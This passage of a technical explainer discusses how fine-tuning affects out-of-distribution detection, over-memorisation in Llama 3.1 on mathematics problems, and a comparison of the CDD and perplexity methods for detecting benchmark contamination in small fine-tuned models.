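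Uppaal and colleagues recommend stopping early if both accuracy and detection matter. This barely lowers accuracy on film reviews, but stopping after one epoch on newsgroup posts lowers it by 6.7 points. Accuracy is even lower, about 61% after 100 epochs, when the pre-trained weights are frozen and only a new final layer is trained. An engineer could instead run two models, using the pre-trained one to detect text from unfamiliar sources and the fine-tuned one to classify, though the pre-trained one would miss unfamiliar topics from a familiar source. RoBERTa is much smaller than current language models and does not generate text, so these figures may not apply to them.

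### Over-memorisation

Ruan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Over-Memorization in Finetuning LLMs for Reasoning Tasks*, studied a later generation of models that do write answers. Their main experiments fine-tuned Llama 3.1, a model with eight billion parameters, on 100,000 mathematics problems with worked solutions. They tracked the accuracy of its final answers and its perplexity on the reference solutions:

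$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid \text{question}, y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1})\right)$$

The $y_t$ are the solution's tokens, which are words or parts of words. A perplexity of 4 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens at each step.

Ruan and colleagues compared checkpoints from epochs 3 and 10 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems similar to the training data. Accuracy rose from 75.6% to 76.4%, but perplexity was about four and a half times higher at epoch 10. They call this combination over-memorisation. It closely resembles the behaviour of the image classifiers whose test loss rose while their accuracy improved.

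A problem usually has many valid solutions, but the training data contain only one or a few. Each training step raises the probability of the token in the reference solution and lowers that of every alternative. The model can still reach the right answer by its own method, but it assigns very low probability to a new solution written differently.

On six other mathematics and science benchmarks, which Ruan and colleagues treat as OOD, average accuracy was 2.1 points lower at epoch 10 (58.1% against 60.2%). About half of that drop came from one benchmark, where accuracy fell from 17.9% to 12.0%, and accuracy on another rose. The model's expected calibration error also rose, from 14.5% at epoch 3 to 20.4% at epoch 10. Ruan and colleagues measured confidence as the average token probability of a generated answer, and at epoch 10 it was above 0.9 for most answers.

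These results measure performance on OOD tasks, not detection of OOD inputs. A model may solve an unfamiliar kind of problem that a detector should flag, or fail on one that a detector does flag. Worse calibration also does not show whether detection gets worse. A direct test would use perplexity or hidden states to score problems from GSM8K and the other benchmarks at both epochs, then compare the AUROCs.

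The experiments show that the choice of checkpoint depends on the measure used. In one set of runs, validation accuracy was best at epoch 9 and validation perplexity was best at epoch 2. The epoch 2 checkpoint scored 2.7 points higher on the OOD benchmarks and 1.3 points lower on the ID ones. Averaging the weights from epochs 3 and 10 gave better results than either checkpoint, with 78.5% on GSM8K and 61.4% on the OOD benchmarks.

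### When memorisation is the signal

A model that has trained on a benchmark's questions can score highly without being good at the task. Contamination detection relies on a difference between training examples and new ones to test whether a model has trained on those questions.

One method, CDD, looks for answers that the model repeats almost word for word:

1. Generate an answer by always choosing the most probable token.
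2. Generate 50 more answers with some randomness.
3. Compute the share of these that differ from the first by no more than 5% of the maximum answer length, which means five token edits in 100.
4. Flag the question if the share exceeds a threshold.

*No Memorization, No Detection* (Sela, 2026) tested CDD on small language models with 70 to 410 million parameters. In the main experiment, the training set contained 300 GSM8K problems plus up to ten copies of each of 100 others. CDD then had to distinguish those 100 from 100 problems the model had never seen. The alternative method flagged problems with low perplexity. The models were fine-tuned with LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged; a higher rank means larger matrices. The table gives accuracy for the largest model after three epochs, where guessing would score 50%.

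| Fine-tuning method | Copies | CDD | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 8 | 10 | 51% | 78% |
| LoRA, rank 256 | 1 | 50% | 75% |
| | 10 | 92% | 100% |
| All weights | 1 | 50% | 100% |
| | 10 | 96% | 100% |

CDD worked only when the model had memorised the answers well enough to reproduce them. Training the rank-8 version for 20 epochs instead of three raised CDD's accuracy from 51% to 92%, but perplexity often revealed contamination much earlier. On competition mathematics problems, CDD stayed at 51% even after full fine-tuning on ten copies, while perplexity reached 98%. The thresholds were set on the same problems used for testing, which inflates both methods' accuracy but makes CDD's failures more convincing.

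Sela describes the cases that only perplexity detects as learning without memorisation, using "memorisation" in a strict sense close to verbatim recall. Van den Burg and Williams use a broader measure, under which a model has memorised an example to some degree whenever training on that example makes it more probable. The contaminated and clean problems came from a random split of one dataset, so a consistent difference in perplexity between them is memorisation in this broader sense.

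After full fine-tuning on a single copy of each contaminated problem, a perplexity threshold that accepted all of those problems would reject practically all the clean ones. An OOD detector using that threshold would raise false alarms, because both sets are equally in-distribution.
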